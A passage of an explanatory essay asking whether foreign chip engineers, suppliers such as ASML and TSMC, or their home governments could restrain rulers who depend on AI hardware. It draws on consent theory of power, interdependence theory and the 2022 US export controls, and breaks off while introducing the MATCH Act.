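# Foreign workers and firms in the AI supply chain as a check on governments

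## Who makes AI hardware and how rulers depend on them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized chips that no country makes alone. American companies design most of them, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the most advanced ones, and a Dutch company builds the machines that print their finest circuits. South Korea supplies most of the fast memory, and Japan supplies a large share of the chemicals. A government that uses AI to run its offices, police its streets or fight its wars therefore needs things from people it does not govern. This is called foreign dependence, a ruler's need for goods, services or skills from people or firms outside the state's citizenry.

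Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and the risk of losing their help has been one restraint on what rulers do. If AI takes over part of that work, some of this power to restrain rulers may pass to the people who make and maintain the hardware. One view is that foreign workers and firms can hold a ruler back much as citizens could. Another is that only foreign governments can, since they decide what their firms may sell. A third is that a ruler who can buy from foreigners what citizens used to provide has less reason to listen to those citizens.

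### From chip design to data center

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the industry as a network of organizations. An organization is "upstream" of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that one of them can hold up the rest of the chain. The network draws on public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026 and contains 4,520 organizations and some 37,000 links. Its coverage is densest around the companies that build large AI models and thinner toward the factories, so the hardware end is best understood by following a single product, the AI accelerator. This kind of chip does the arithmetic of AI models in parallel.

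An AI chip begins as a design. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design accelerators to sell, and Google and Amazon design their own. None of the four manufactures its chips. The workers in short supply at these companies are the architects who lay out the processor and the engineers who check the design before it is manufactured, because an error found later can delay the chip by months.

A lithography machine then prints the pattern on a silicon wafer. It projects light through or off a master copy of the pattern and shrinks the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The Rayleigh criterion gives the size of the smallest feature it can print, CD = k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers what chipmakers gain by tuning the optics and the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths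 down to 193 nanometers, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers. Chipmakers can print small features with DUV by exposing a layer several times, but this takes more steps and tends to yield fewer good chips. The Dutch company ASML competes with Canon and Nikon of Japan in DUV but has no competitor in EUV.

ASML is thus the clearest chokepoint in the chain. The company reported more than 44,000 employees in its *Strategic report* for 2025, including over 16,000 in research and development and around 10,000 in customer support. It had 5,100 suppliers, of which only about 900 contribute to the machines themselves. One of these, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, is the sole source of ASML's lenses and mirrors. ASML warns investors that it would effectively cease to do business if Zeiss ended the relationship or stopped making optics for long.

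A refusal to work would matter most among the customer support staff, because their work continues after the sale. Field service covers installation, repair, software updates and spare parts at the customer's factory. About 95 percent of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a buyer can need parts and expertise for decades after the purchase. ASML says engineers with the necessary knowledge are scarce and rarely available from other industries, so it trains its own. These engineers may still be replaceable, since about 52 percent of ASML's employees have been there for less than five years, which means the company has trained many newcomers quickly with the help of experienced colleagues.

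These people are not all Dutch. ASML works from more than 60 locations, and only 28 percent of its employees are foreigners in the country where they work. The same ASML publication profiles an EUV support engineer who works in Chandler, Arizona. If the company-wide proportion holds for service staff, most of those who keep a given machine running are nationals of the country where it stands. Dependence on a foreign firm therefore does not necessarily mean dependence on foreign workers. To a ruler in Washington, the engineers who service machines in Taiwan are foreigners, but most of those in Arizona are probably fellow citizens who work for a foreign firm.

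Lithography is one step in a cycle that factories repeat for every layer of a chip. They deposit a material, coat it with photoresist (a light-sensitive chemical), expose it, bake and develop it, etch away unwanted material, sometimes bombard the wafer with ions, and strip off the remaining resist. Tokyo Electron of Japan is the leading maker of the machines that coat and develop wafers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, are strong in deposition, etching and inspection. Japanese chemical companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo supply most of the advanced photoresist. The people hardest to replace at this stage are chemists and equipment engineers who know how to keep a material or a machine consistent from one batch to the next. In 2025 China restricted exports of certain rare earth elements, which are used in magnets in ASML's machines, and later suspended the restrictions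 for a year.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the fabrication, with Samsung and Intel as its main rivals at the leading edge. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months and hundreds of steps. TSMC employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. The rarest are the process engineers who find out why some chips on a wafer fail and adjust the line until fewer do. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, including phone makers and car makers. This range makes it harder for factory staff to refuse work, since a technician has little way of knowing which government will end up using the chips from a given wafer.

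An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another so that data reaches the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it. Their specialists thin the chips, stack them and bond the layers. Memory makers increasingly use EUV machines, so they also depend on ASML. In the next step, packaging, engineers mount the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base, and a bad join can waste every expensive part on it. TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan.

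Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, also Taiwanese, assemble the finished parts into servers, which cloud companies install in data centers. The data centers need skilled electricians and technicians, but most countries can find or train them at home. Suppliers have less leverage by this stage. Accelerators in the racks are part of the installed stock, the chips and machines that a government or its firms already have and that keep working for a time if supply stops.

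Data annotators, who label and write the examples that AI models learn from, are also part of the supply chain. But an employer can usually replace annotators much faster than EUV engineers, so whether foreign workers can restrain a government depends on those with scarcer skills.

### Power as other people's cooperation

The consent theory of power, which predates AI, is what makes such workers politically interesting. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, based his account of nonviolent resistance on it. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argued that rulers have no power of their own. Their power "comes from the society which they govern", through people who obey orders, run offices, pay for things and supply expertise. Even force depends on this help, because a ruler needs police and soldiers to apply it, and they too can become lax or mutiny. In this theory,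 if enough people withhold their help, and keep withholding it under punishment, the ruler's power dissolves. "Consent" here includes grudging or passive compliance.

Sharp named six sources of political power. The right-hand column below applies them to foreign makers of AI hardware, a case he did not consider.

| Source of power | What Sharp meant by it | What foreign hardware makers contribute |
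|---|---|---|
| Authority | How far subjects accept the ruler's right to rule | Nothing |
| Human resources | How many people obey or help, and how they organize | Little; the numbers are small |
| Skills and knowledge | What those people are able to do for the ruler | A great deal |
| Intangible factors | Habits of obedience, a common faith or ideology | Nothing direct |
| Material resources | Property, money, natural resources, communications, transport | Chips, machines, spare parts |
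| Sanctions | Punishments for subjects, and pressure on other rulers | Indirect: surveillance systems and weapons that run on the chips |

Foreign suppliers contribute to two of Sharp's six sources of power and, to a lesser extent, a third. Their contribution could still be decisive, because Sharp held that rulers depend on "special personnel" as well as on the general population. ASML and TSMC together employ roughly 135,000 people, fewer than many armies do, and only some of them would be hard to replace quickly.

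Under this theory, individual refusal is seldom enough, because a ruler can deal with isolated objectors one at a time. Sharp therefore emphasized organized bodies that can act independently, such as churches, occupational groups, towns and parties. Writers on civil resistance often call such a body a pillar of support, meaning that a ruler needs its cooperation to rule. According to Sharp, how far a society can control its rulers depends on how many of these bodies exist, how independent they are, which sources of power they hold and how badly the ruler needs those sources.

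Brian Martin, a social scientist who has written widely on nonviolence, thought this picture too simple. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a sympathetic review of Sharp's earlier books, Martin (1989) objected that Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects and explains obedience mostly through individual psychology, such as habit, fear, self-interest and a sense of duty. Martin argued that much of what holds people in place is structural. In a bureaucracy, almost everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Workers could in principle walk out of a factory and set up on their own, but the police would protect the owner's property and the owner would hire replacements. Capitalism also pays the people it exploits, which gives them reasons to keep it going. Martin added that how far people can withdraw support in practice depends on technology, because a community that can feed and shelter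 itself can resist for longer than one that relies on distant suppliers. He still judged Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than the structural theories he compared it with.

The criticism applies more strongly to chipmaking than to most of Sharp's own cases. Martin observed that the consent theory works best where there is an obvious oppressor. An engineer who services a lithography machine in Tainan works for ASML, which supplies TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells to a cloud company, whose customer may be a government. Four contracts separate the engineer from the ruler, and each company in between has commercial reasons to keep supplying its customers. Refusing to repair a Taiwanese company's machine is a different act from refusing to obey a dictator, even if it might eventually weaken the dictator.

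Sharp's cooperating groups also consist mostly of the ruler's own subjects. He allowed that a ruling group might be foreign, but it would still need the help of the people it rules. A ruler cannot easily arrest a foreign supplier's engineer who lives in Veldhoven, so the fear that keeps many subjects obedient is weaker. The grievance that moves subjects to resist is weaker too, because the engineer does not live under the regime. The engineer also answers to a home government, the state with legal authority over the supplier and its staff. Sharp's theory explains how losing such people's help could hurt a ruler, but it gives little guidance on whether they would ever withhold it.

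### Workers, managers and home governments

A supplier's workers, its board or its home government can each stop the flow of hardware and service. The network that Cen and colleagues built shows companies and government bodies as separate points but excludes individual people. A link from ASML to TSMC therefore looks the same whether ASML's engineers, its board or the Dutch state would break it.

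Worker refusal happens when employees themselves decide to stop work that serves a particular ruler. Some of the organization this would require already exists. ASML (2025) reported that collective bargaining agreements cover 62 percent of its employees worldwide, including agreements with the union IG Metall for its Berlin site and with a chemical, textile and food workers' union in South Korea. In the Netherlands, management must often obtain the advice or consent of an elected works council on matters such as reorganizations, mergers and changes in employment conditions, though the company's examples do not include the choice of customers. In Taiwan, where much of ASML's equipment is installed, employees elect representatives, but the company lists no collective agreement. These bodies are designed to bargain over pay and conditions, and the ability to strike over wages is only part of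 what a political refusal would require. ASML names strikes at its suppliers among the possible causes of disruption.

A firm's management can withdraw supply without its staff's agreement by declining an order, delaying a shipment or recalling its engineers. This takes far less coordination than a refusal by workers, since a handful of executives can decide it, but those executives also answer for the lost revenue. In 2025, ASML's two largest customers accounted for 38 percent of its sales. Dropping one of them over the conduct of a government further down the supply chain would be very expensive, and shareholders might well contest the decision.

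The last route is an order from a company's home government, which can forbid a sale or refuse the license it requires. ASML already needs licenses to export its EUV machines and some of its DUV machines, and it does not control who receives them. Such an order binds managers and engineers whatever they think of the customer. A halted shipment is therefore poor evidence of anyone's conscience, because when the law requires a company to stop serving a country, its employees may have been eager to stop, indifferent, or opposed.

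The workers, companies and governments that could withhold AI hardware from a ruler can work against each other or reinforce each other. Managers can replace strikers or move the work to another site, and a government can license a sale that a company's staff object to. But employees can also press their company to leave a market, and the company can then ask its government for a rule that would bind its competitors too. People who claim that "the supply chain" would restrain a ruler often don't specify which of these parties would act.

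### Restraint at home and restraint abroad

Foreign workers and firms are supposed to restrain rulers from power grabs, which means taking or keeping control of a state unlawfully. Outsiders, soldiers or a leader already in office can attempt one. Examples include a general who arrests the cabinet and a president who cancels an election they seem likely to lose.

Restraining a power grab at home, by making it fail or deterring anyone from trying, is different from restraining a state's conduct abroad, such as whether it invades a neighbor or what weapons it builds. Both can depend on access to the same machines and chips, so people easily mistake success at one for evidence about the other. But a leader who abandons a war for lack of chips may still rule without elections for years. Existing controls on chip technology for China are mainly meant to restrain its conduct abroad. The American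 and Dutch governments want to limit China's military and technological strength, and they have not made the controls conditional on how its leaders gained office or when they leave it.

Suppliers also need more judgment to restrain a government's conduct at home than its aggression abroad. An invasion is usually visible from outside, but a leader who overstays in office can often cite a court ruling, an emergency decree or a disputed vote count. Foreign engineers, executives or ministers would have to decide whether the leader had broken the country's constitution, and a mistake could cut off a lawful government.

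## The case that foreign workers and firms restrain a ruler

In *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent* (1994), Ralph Summy, a scholar of nonviolence, argued that a ruler's dependence on the people who resist determines whether nonviolent resistance succeeds. He was responding to critics, who often say that it works only against opponents with scruples and fails against a ruler who is willing to kill. A brutal ruler who needs coal has to keep enough miners alive and at work, whereas a much milder one can ignore a group that supplies nothing. Summy thought dependence could rest on self-interest or on a sense of shared humanity. He expected resisters to fail where they could establish neither, even through third parties.

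The third parties matter most for foreign suppliers. Summy wrote that if a ruler needs nothing from the resisters, they can appeal to or coerce someone the ruler does need to act in their place. For example, he credited American voters, soldiers and draft resisters with ending the Vietnam War because they had leverage over the American government that the Vietnamese communists lacked. This gives too little weight to the Vietnamese armies, but it is easy to see how the domestic pressure worked.

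A ruler can escape this kind of pressure if he can replace sympathetic outsiders with indifferent ones. In another of his cases, prisoners in the Soviet labor camps at Vorkuta went on strike in 1953, and sympathetic Russian guards slipped them supplies and spread leaflets between the camps. Soldiers who spoke no Russian later replaced the guards, and the strike eventually collapsed.

Automation could leave citizens with as little leverage over their own ruler as the Vietnamese had over the US government. The third party with leverage would then be whoever supplies and maintains the AI systems. Gene Sharp's consent theory can include these people, because a ruler also needs the consent of "those who feed, clothe, and arm" the police and soldiers, as *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (Martin, 2010) notes. Foreign chipmakers are among those who arm the police if the police are automated.

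### The great chain of nonviolence

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung described how resisters might reach a third party, a hypothesis he named the "great chain of nonviolence" in *Principles of Nonviolent Action* (1989). Martin and Varney (2003) explained and extended it in *Nonviolence theory*.

Galtung began with Gandhi's hope that people who suffer without hitting back will change their oppressors' hearts. Social distance often prevents this, because oppressors who regard a group as inferior or less than human can watch its members suffer without feeling guilty. They may still listen to people closer to themselves, such as relatives, colleagues or their own voters. Galtung therefore argued that the oppressed should win the sympathy of a group with ties to both sides, so that this group presses the oppressor. If no group is close enough to both, several can form a chain in which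 each persuades the next.

Gandhi's salt campaign of 1930 fits this pattern. Protesters walked into police batons without resisting, and the beatings only got worse. But the American journalist Webb Miller reported the violence, and his reports helped turn international opinion against British rule. The protesters influenced the British government through newspaper readers abroad, even though they failed to move the police who were beating them.

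Galtung applied the hypothesis to seven conflicts, and Martin and Varney added three, including the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the clearest power grab on the list. The intermediaries in that case were journalists, soldiers, officials and parts of the KGB. They had links to the plotters and to ordinary citizens, and they lived under the state the plotters were trying to take over. In all ten cases, the intermediaries belonged to the oppressors' society or that of the oppressed, and none was a foreign supplier.

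A foreign chip engineer is a different sort of intermediary. The engineer may share no language, friends or party with the ruler, who may not care what the engineer thinks. Summy's account fits this case better than Galtung's. Summy pointed out that rulers can ignore people they don't despise because they need nothing from them. By the same logic, rulers may have to heed people they feel no closeness to if they depend on them. In a chain that runs through foreign suppliers, closeness would help citizens persuade the engineers, and the ruler's dependence on the engineers would give the engineers leverage.

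Galtung also warned that intermediaries may keep the gains for themselves, as he thought India's elite did after independence. A supplier that has stopped shipments to a ruler could likewise resume them in return for a better contract, even if the ruler has not held an election.

### A worked example

Nobody seems to have published an argument that connects these ideas to AI hardware and power grabs, so this section puts one together. Summy and Galtung wrote about resistance in general, long before today's AI industry existed, and neither claimed that chipmakers could bring down a ruler.

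Suppose a president loses an election, has a compliant court annul the result and stays in office. AI systems handle most tax collection, welfare payments and police surveillance, so the offices keep running when civil servants walk out. The systems run on AI chips from a foreign company, and the government's data centers need replacement chips, spare parts and software updates. The company's engineers live abroad, so the president cannot jail them or threaten their families. The president cannot fire them either, because they work for the company.

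The president's opponents get evidence of the fraud to journalists and trade unions in the engineers' country. The engineers announce that they will not prepare shipments or provide support for this customer, much as Scottish workers at East Kilbride refused to repair jet engines for Chile's air force in the 1970s. Their company would rather lose one customer than much of its technical staff, so it stops the supply.

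| Link | What has to happen | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens to messengers | Exiles, unions or reporters get evidence out of the country | Censorship, or two plausible accounts of who won |
| Messengers to engineers | Engineers hear the news, believe it and learn that their own work is involved | Resellers and cloud companies that hide the final customer |
| Engineers to company | Enough people with scarce skills refuse together | Dismissals, or colleagues at another site who take over |
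| Company to ruler | The company stops supply and no one else fills the gap | Smugglers, rival suppliers, or a home government that orders delivery |
| Lost supply to lost power | The systems that keep the ruler in office get worse | Large stocks, or chips moved from hospitals to the police |

All five links have to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would work about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 percent figure is only illustrative, but a series of fairly likely steps can add up to an unlikely result. Martin and Varney were more hopeful about chains in general. They expected links to be weak more often than missing, based on research into "small worlds", networks in which a few random ties are enough to connect almost anyone to anyone else by a short route. That is probably right for chips too, since contracts already connect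 the engineers to the ruler, but it is much less certain that the engineers would act on the connection.

A shortage of chips could indirectly remove a president from office. A president with automated police still depends on some people, perhaps generals, senior officials and bankers. If these supporters expect the government's systems to decay because foreign engineers refuse to work, they may desert the government before the decay is visible. The engineers would then matter mostly for their effect on people inside the country. A refusal that looked temporary, or that outsiders could easily work around, would not have this effect.

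The example also relies on engineers who can single out one customer, but the people who are hardest to replace often can't. Supply is more concentrated further upstream, according to *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026). But an ASML engineer who stops servicing a TSMC factory delays chips for all of that factory's customers, not just the president. Staff who ship and support finished accelerators can refuse to serve one government alone, though their company may find it easier to replace them.

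Both kinds of leverage combine if the ruler's country has its own chip factories. Lithography engineers could withhold field service from those factories without disrupting chip supply elsewhere. The ruler could arrest local service staff, so the leverage beyond the ruler's reach would depend mainly on specialists, parts and software from abroad.

### Conditions for success

The ruler must need the input badly enough that losing it hurts. The researcher Alex Schmid set a similar condition in the 1980s, when a Leiden University team examined, for the Dutch government, whether unarmed resistance could defend the Netherlands against a Soviet invasion. In Martin and Varney's summary, one of his ten conditions for success was that the attacker depend to some extent on the defenders or one of their allies. Schmid judged the Soviet Union economically invulnerable and concluded that the resistance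 would fail. A government that imports all its accelerators is much more exposed than he thought the Soviet Union was. Martin and Varney replied that the Soviet system soon collapsed from internal weaknesses, largely without outside pressure. That counts against Schmid's confidence in Soviet strength, but it is hardly evidence that foreigners can bring down a regime.

Market share is a poor measure of how much a ruler needs a supplier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists other factors that determine how strong a chokepoint is: switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to approve a new supplier's product or build new capacity. A company with 90 percent of a market has little leverage over a buyer with three years of stock. But a small maker of an unusual chemical could stop a factory within weeks if nobody else's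 product works in the same process.

Suppliers must also learn of the power grab and object to it. Foreigners have an advantage because the ruler does not control their newspapers and cannot easily punish them for reading about it, but they also have less reason to pay attention. Schmid's study included the Lithuanian partisans who fought Soviet rule after 1944, many of whom hoped that a war between the West and the Soviet Union would save them. Their hopes of Western support faded with the end of the Korean War. The parallel is loose, since the partisans were armed fighters hoping for military rescue, but they too relied heavily on outsiders who were paying attention to other things.

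Workers who object must be able to act together. A few hundred specialists at one company can find each other more easily than millions of citizens can. If the company's managers stopped supplying the government, their staff would not have to risk dismissal, but this would achieve little if a competitor filled the order.

Finally, the loss must arrive in time. To stop a power grab that is already under way, a cut-off has to satisfy roughly this inequality, with every period counted from the day of the power grab except the two that follow from earlier steps:

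T(learn) + T(organize) + T(stock) < the smaller of T(consolidate) and T(substitute)

To stop a ruler, a refusal by foreign suppliers has to cause a shortage before the ruler can secure the army, courts and press or find another source. Suppliers first need time to establish what happened, then to agree on a refusal and carry it out, and the installed stock and spare parts last for some time after that. If these stages take one month, two months and nine months, the shortage begins after a year, which is too late to stop a ruler who can purge the army in six months.

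Deterrence is somewhat easier, because a would-be ruler who expects to govern for decades may care about losses that begin in the second year, though one who faces prison on leaving office probably won't. Leaders already in power can also stockpile before they break the law and describe the purchases as ordinary modernization. Officers planning a coup can't do this, so the threat of a cut-off may deter them more because they would take over a state that suppliers refuse to serve than because of the shortage itself.

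### Several countries, each with a veto

A ruler would also have to satisfy several suppliers at once. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) emphasizes that AI hardware is concentrated at several stages that cannot substitute for one another. According to IAI's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), ASML's monopoly gives the Netherlands, and by extension the European Union, potential leverage. Germany in turn has leverage over ASML through two German companies, Trumpf, which supplies high-power laser amplifiers, and Zeiss, which supplies optics.

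Even the United States would struggle to escape its dependence on foreign workers and firms. TSMC makes leading-edge chips in Arizona, but the Center for European Policy Analysis expects most American-made wafers to keep depending on processes, suppliers and know-how based in Taiwan, including for advanced packaging. A president who seized every chip factory in the country would still want Taiwanese packaging, South Korean memory, Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

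A ruler needs every supplier in the AI supply chain to cooperate, so a single foreign supplier's refusal may be enough to restrain the ruler. Suppose five suppliers each had a 20 percent chance of cutting off the ruler. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

But the five vetoes are probably not independent. Allied governments consult one another, companies watch their competitors, and the same fear of retaliation may hold all of them back. If all five would act only in the same circumstances, the chance falls back to 20 percent, the same as with one veto. The vetoes would also take effect at different speeds. A halt to memory shipments would delay the next batch of accelerators, while a halt to new lithography machines would mainly limit factories that are still being built.

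*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments keep the chip supply chain narrow, because they could then track new chips more easily and would have fewer factories to monitor if they agreed to restrain AI development. In that plan, governments use the supply chain's chokepoints against dangerous AI. Whether anyone could use them against a government is a separate question, but both kinds of restraint would weaken if every large state built its own supply chain.

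### Chokepoints as workers' power

Some labor organizers already treat AI's supply chain as a place where workers can exert pressure. Ben Carroll, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin (2026), focuses on the equipment that powers data centers. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries supply over 75 percent of the world's gas turbines, and orders stretch into 2030. Their main American plants, in Greenville, Charlotte and Savannah, employ roughly 4,500 people in total. Makers of large power transformers cluster in the same part of the South. Carroll argues that a stoppage there would have cascading effects and give workers powerful leverage over the AI build-out.

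Carroll is the organizing coordinator of the Southern Workers Assembly, which recruits people to take jobs in strategic industries and organize from inside. The group began with electric vehicles and batteries and is now starting similar work in power equipment, with a possible general strike on May Day 2028 in mind. A worker refusal would need this kind of preparation, which takes years.

Carroll, however, wants workers to use their leverage to win demands on automation, the climate and the distribution of profits, and does not discuss power grabs or refusing to serve foreign rulers. The leverage is also mostly over data centers that have not been built, because installed turbines would keep running until they needed parts. To a ruler outside the United States, the workers in Greenville would be foreign suppliers, but the White House could also delay that ruler's turbines. According to Carroll,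 it is considering moving American data-center companies ahead of foreign buyers in GE Vernova's order queue, which would delay foreign orders whatever the workers thought of the buyers.

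## The case that only governments hold this power

The turbine queue illustrates the second view of foreign dependence. On this view, a supplier's apparent power is really interstate leverage, pressure that one government puts on another by threatening to withhold something the other needs.

### Dependence between unequal partners

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade strengthens a state in two ways. It brings in goods the state needs, including for war, which he called the supply effect. It also gives the state influence over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped, which he called the influence effect.

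The influence effect depends on one economy being much larger than the other. Suppose trade between two countries benefits each by $10 billion a year. If one economy produces $2 trillion a year and the other $50 billion, ending the trade costs the first 0.5 percent of its output and the second 20 percent. Either government can threaten to stop trading, but only the larger one's threat will frighten the other. The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes Hirschman's idea that a large state can steer commerce toward smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. His main example was Nazi Germany, which did this to Bulgaria, Hungary and their neighbors in the 1930s.

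Hirschman also looked at how painful it would be for the weaker country to adjust to losing the trade, and at who inside it depended on the trade for income. Tobacco growers with one big foreign customer will urge their own government to stay friendly with that customer's government.

In this account, merchants do the buying and selling, but governments hold the power. A state gains influence over countries that depend on trading with it because, as a sovereign, it can interrupt that trade. Hirschman thought this right to interrupt trade was the root of the problem, and he proposed taking control of trade away from national governments.

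His theory only partly fits AI hardware. The Dutch economy is far smaller than those of the United States and China, yet chipmakers in both countries need Dutch machines. The Netherlands gets this leverage from its position in the supply network rather than from the size of its economy.

### A central position and the law to use it

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Money, data and goods often pass through a few hubs, which businesses built for efficiency, usually without coercion in mind. In Farrell and Newman's terms, a state can use a hub to cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect") or to watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

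One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury obtained records from it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union, under American pressure, prohibited it from serving them.

A state can do this only if the hub is hard to bypass and the state has legal authority over it, along with officials and laws capable of using that authority. A government with a vital factory on its soil but no export-control law could do little with it at short notice, and even excellent laws would give little power to a government whose companies are all marginal.

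Economists can estimate how hard a hub is to avoid with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is partly named after Hirschman because he devised an early version of it for the 1945 book. It is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A single supplier scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10² = 1,000. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. *Artificial Intelligence* puts leading-edge lithography at 10,000, advanced packaging at 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory at 4,174, compared with 1,410 for cloud computing. These scores show how few suppliers a ruler could turn to, but not who can give those suppliers orders.

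A company can occupy a hub in the supply chain without having authority over other companies. If ASML refused to sell DUV machines to a ruler, it could not stop Canon and Nikon from taking the order. The Japanese government could stop both of them, and the Dutch and Japanese governments together could stop all three. *Artificial Intelligence* also cites a 2026 model by Clayton and colleagues in which a dominant state coordinates threats across many economic relationships to extract concessions. ASML can withhold only its own products, whereas a government could also use tariffs, loans and visas.

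### The October 2022 withdrawal

The clearest case of a state using a chip workforce as a policy tool is a set of export controls that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on October 7, 2022. The rules aimed to limit China's ability to make advanced chips and build supercomputers. Export controls usually apply to goods and technology, but some of these rules applied to people. From October 12, "US persons" needed a license to help certain Chinese factories make chips, even when they worked only with foreign equipment.

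The law firm Covington explained the terms to its clients. US persons included citizens, green-card holders and certain people under legal protection, such as refugees, wherever they lived and whoever employed them. The term also covered anyone physically in the United States, and American companies with their foreign branches. The factories were those making any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with transistors that are not flat
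- flash memory with 128 or more layers
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or below

A US person needed a license to ship equipment to such a factory, help arrange a shipment or service a machine there. BIS would presume against granting the license, but would decide case by case if the factory's owner was headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

BIS could do this without a vote in Congress because existing regulations already barred US persons from supporting weapons of mass destruction without a license. BIS informed them that helping these factories "could involve" such support. The rule took effect before the 60-day public comment period ended.

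Within days, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had started or were preparing to withdraw employees from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced memory maker, according to unnamed people cited in Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory*. These employees worked inside YMTC's factory and helped tune its production. American toolmakers soon removed support staff from virtually all the Chinese chip factories they served, including those of SMIC and CXMT, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same*. YMTC asked its own US persons to leave while it worked out how to comply.

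*Tech war*, by Pan, Cao and Qu, reports that the Dutch company ASML sent its American managers a memo telling US employees, including green-card holders, not to serve customers in China directly or indirectly until further notice. The company was still working out which factories the rule covered.

BIS made the main decision, and companies chose how cautiously to comply. BIS had not published a list of covered factories, and an official said it would not. A toolmaker that wrongly assumed a factory was not covered would break the law, so some appear to have stopped all support in China for a time, including work the rule may have allowed. Lam estimated that the restrictions would cost it up to $2.5 billion in 2023.

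The cause is slightly less certain for YMTC than for the others. BIS had also put the company on its Unverified List, which is for firms when BIS cannot confirm their honesty about the use of American goods. Transport Topics noted that suppliers might have been reacting to that listing, but BIS was responsible for both measures.

The engineers had the least say. The China Project called it inaccurate to claim that Washington had forced all US persons in Chinese chipmaking to resign, and in a narrow sense that is right. A toolmaker's engineer could go home and keep the job. An American employed by YMTC could apply for a license, with little hope of getting one, or look for work outside the restricted factories. Moving to another employer in the same line of work did not help, because the restriction applied to the person, not the employer. In principle, an engineer could also give up a green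 card or citizenship. US persons could not lawfully continue this work without a license, and many apparently resigned or considered resigning.

ASML's case is close to a natural experiment. Its American and Dutch engineers had served the same customers and presumably held a similar range of opinions about China. The memo stopped the Americans' work, but ASML could keep using Dutch engineers outside the United States because the rule did not bind them. U.S. citizenship or a green card determined who stopped work, whatever the engineers thought of the Chinese government.

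This is strong evidence that a state can withdraw a skilled workforce in about a week. Because the order arrived before any workers had tried to withdraw on their own, the episode does not show that they were unable to.

### How American law reaches foreign firms

The 2022 rule affected ASML through its American staff, but Washington can also restrict a foreign company through its products. An extraterritorial export control restricts sales or services by foreign firms, usually because they use technology from the state imposing it. American law provides several grounds for applying such controls.

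| Connection to the United States | What the US can restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The item is American | Its export, and its resale from one foreign country to another | An Applied Materials machine sold to YMTC |
| A foreign item has American parts | Its sale, if the parts exceed a set share of its value | A Dutch machine with American components |
| American technology helped to make a foreign item | Its sale to certain buyers, places or uses, even with no American parts | Chips that TSMC made for Huawei |
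| A US person does the work | The work itself, even on wholly foreign equipment | ASML's American engineers in 2022 |

Connections through technology fall under the foreign direct product rules, which reach furthest. As Covington described them, each rule has two tests, and an item must meet both. The first is whether the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The second concerns where the item is going, who will use it or what for. For example, the 2022 rule for advanced chips applied only if the seller knew that the chip was bound for China or for a product bound for China. "Know" has a broad legal meaning here, and sellers have to make reasonable inquiries.

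Every chip company operating globally uses American tools, according to The China Project, so chips made in Taiwan can fall under American law. The US government used this reach against Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company. It extended its export rules in May 2020, and by September the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could no longer supply Huawei.

Washington's main threat to a foreign company that disobeys is to treat it as it treated YMTC. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the United States could in principle cut the company off from American technology, fine it or seize its assets. A chip factory would soon be in trouble if its American machines were no longer maintained, and ASML owns Cymer, a maker of laser light sources based in San Diego. The United States can therefore use one chokepoint to gain control of another. But this also gives foreign firms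 a reason to design American technology out of their products, which would eventually weaken the threat.

ASML therefore answers to more than one government. It is a Dutch company, but the United States has authority over part of its workforce and claims authority over many of its machines. Sometimes the United States instead presses the Dutch government to act. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China.

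### The MATCH Act

Under that arrangement, American toolmakers could no longer maintain machines in China's advanced factories after 2022, but Dutch and Japanese law still allowed ASML and Tokyo Electron to do so. On April 2, 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses to close this gap.

The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) sets a timetable that starts on the day the bill becomes law:

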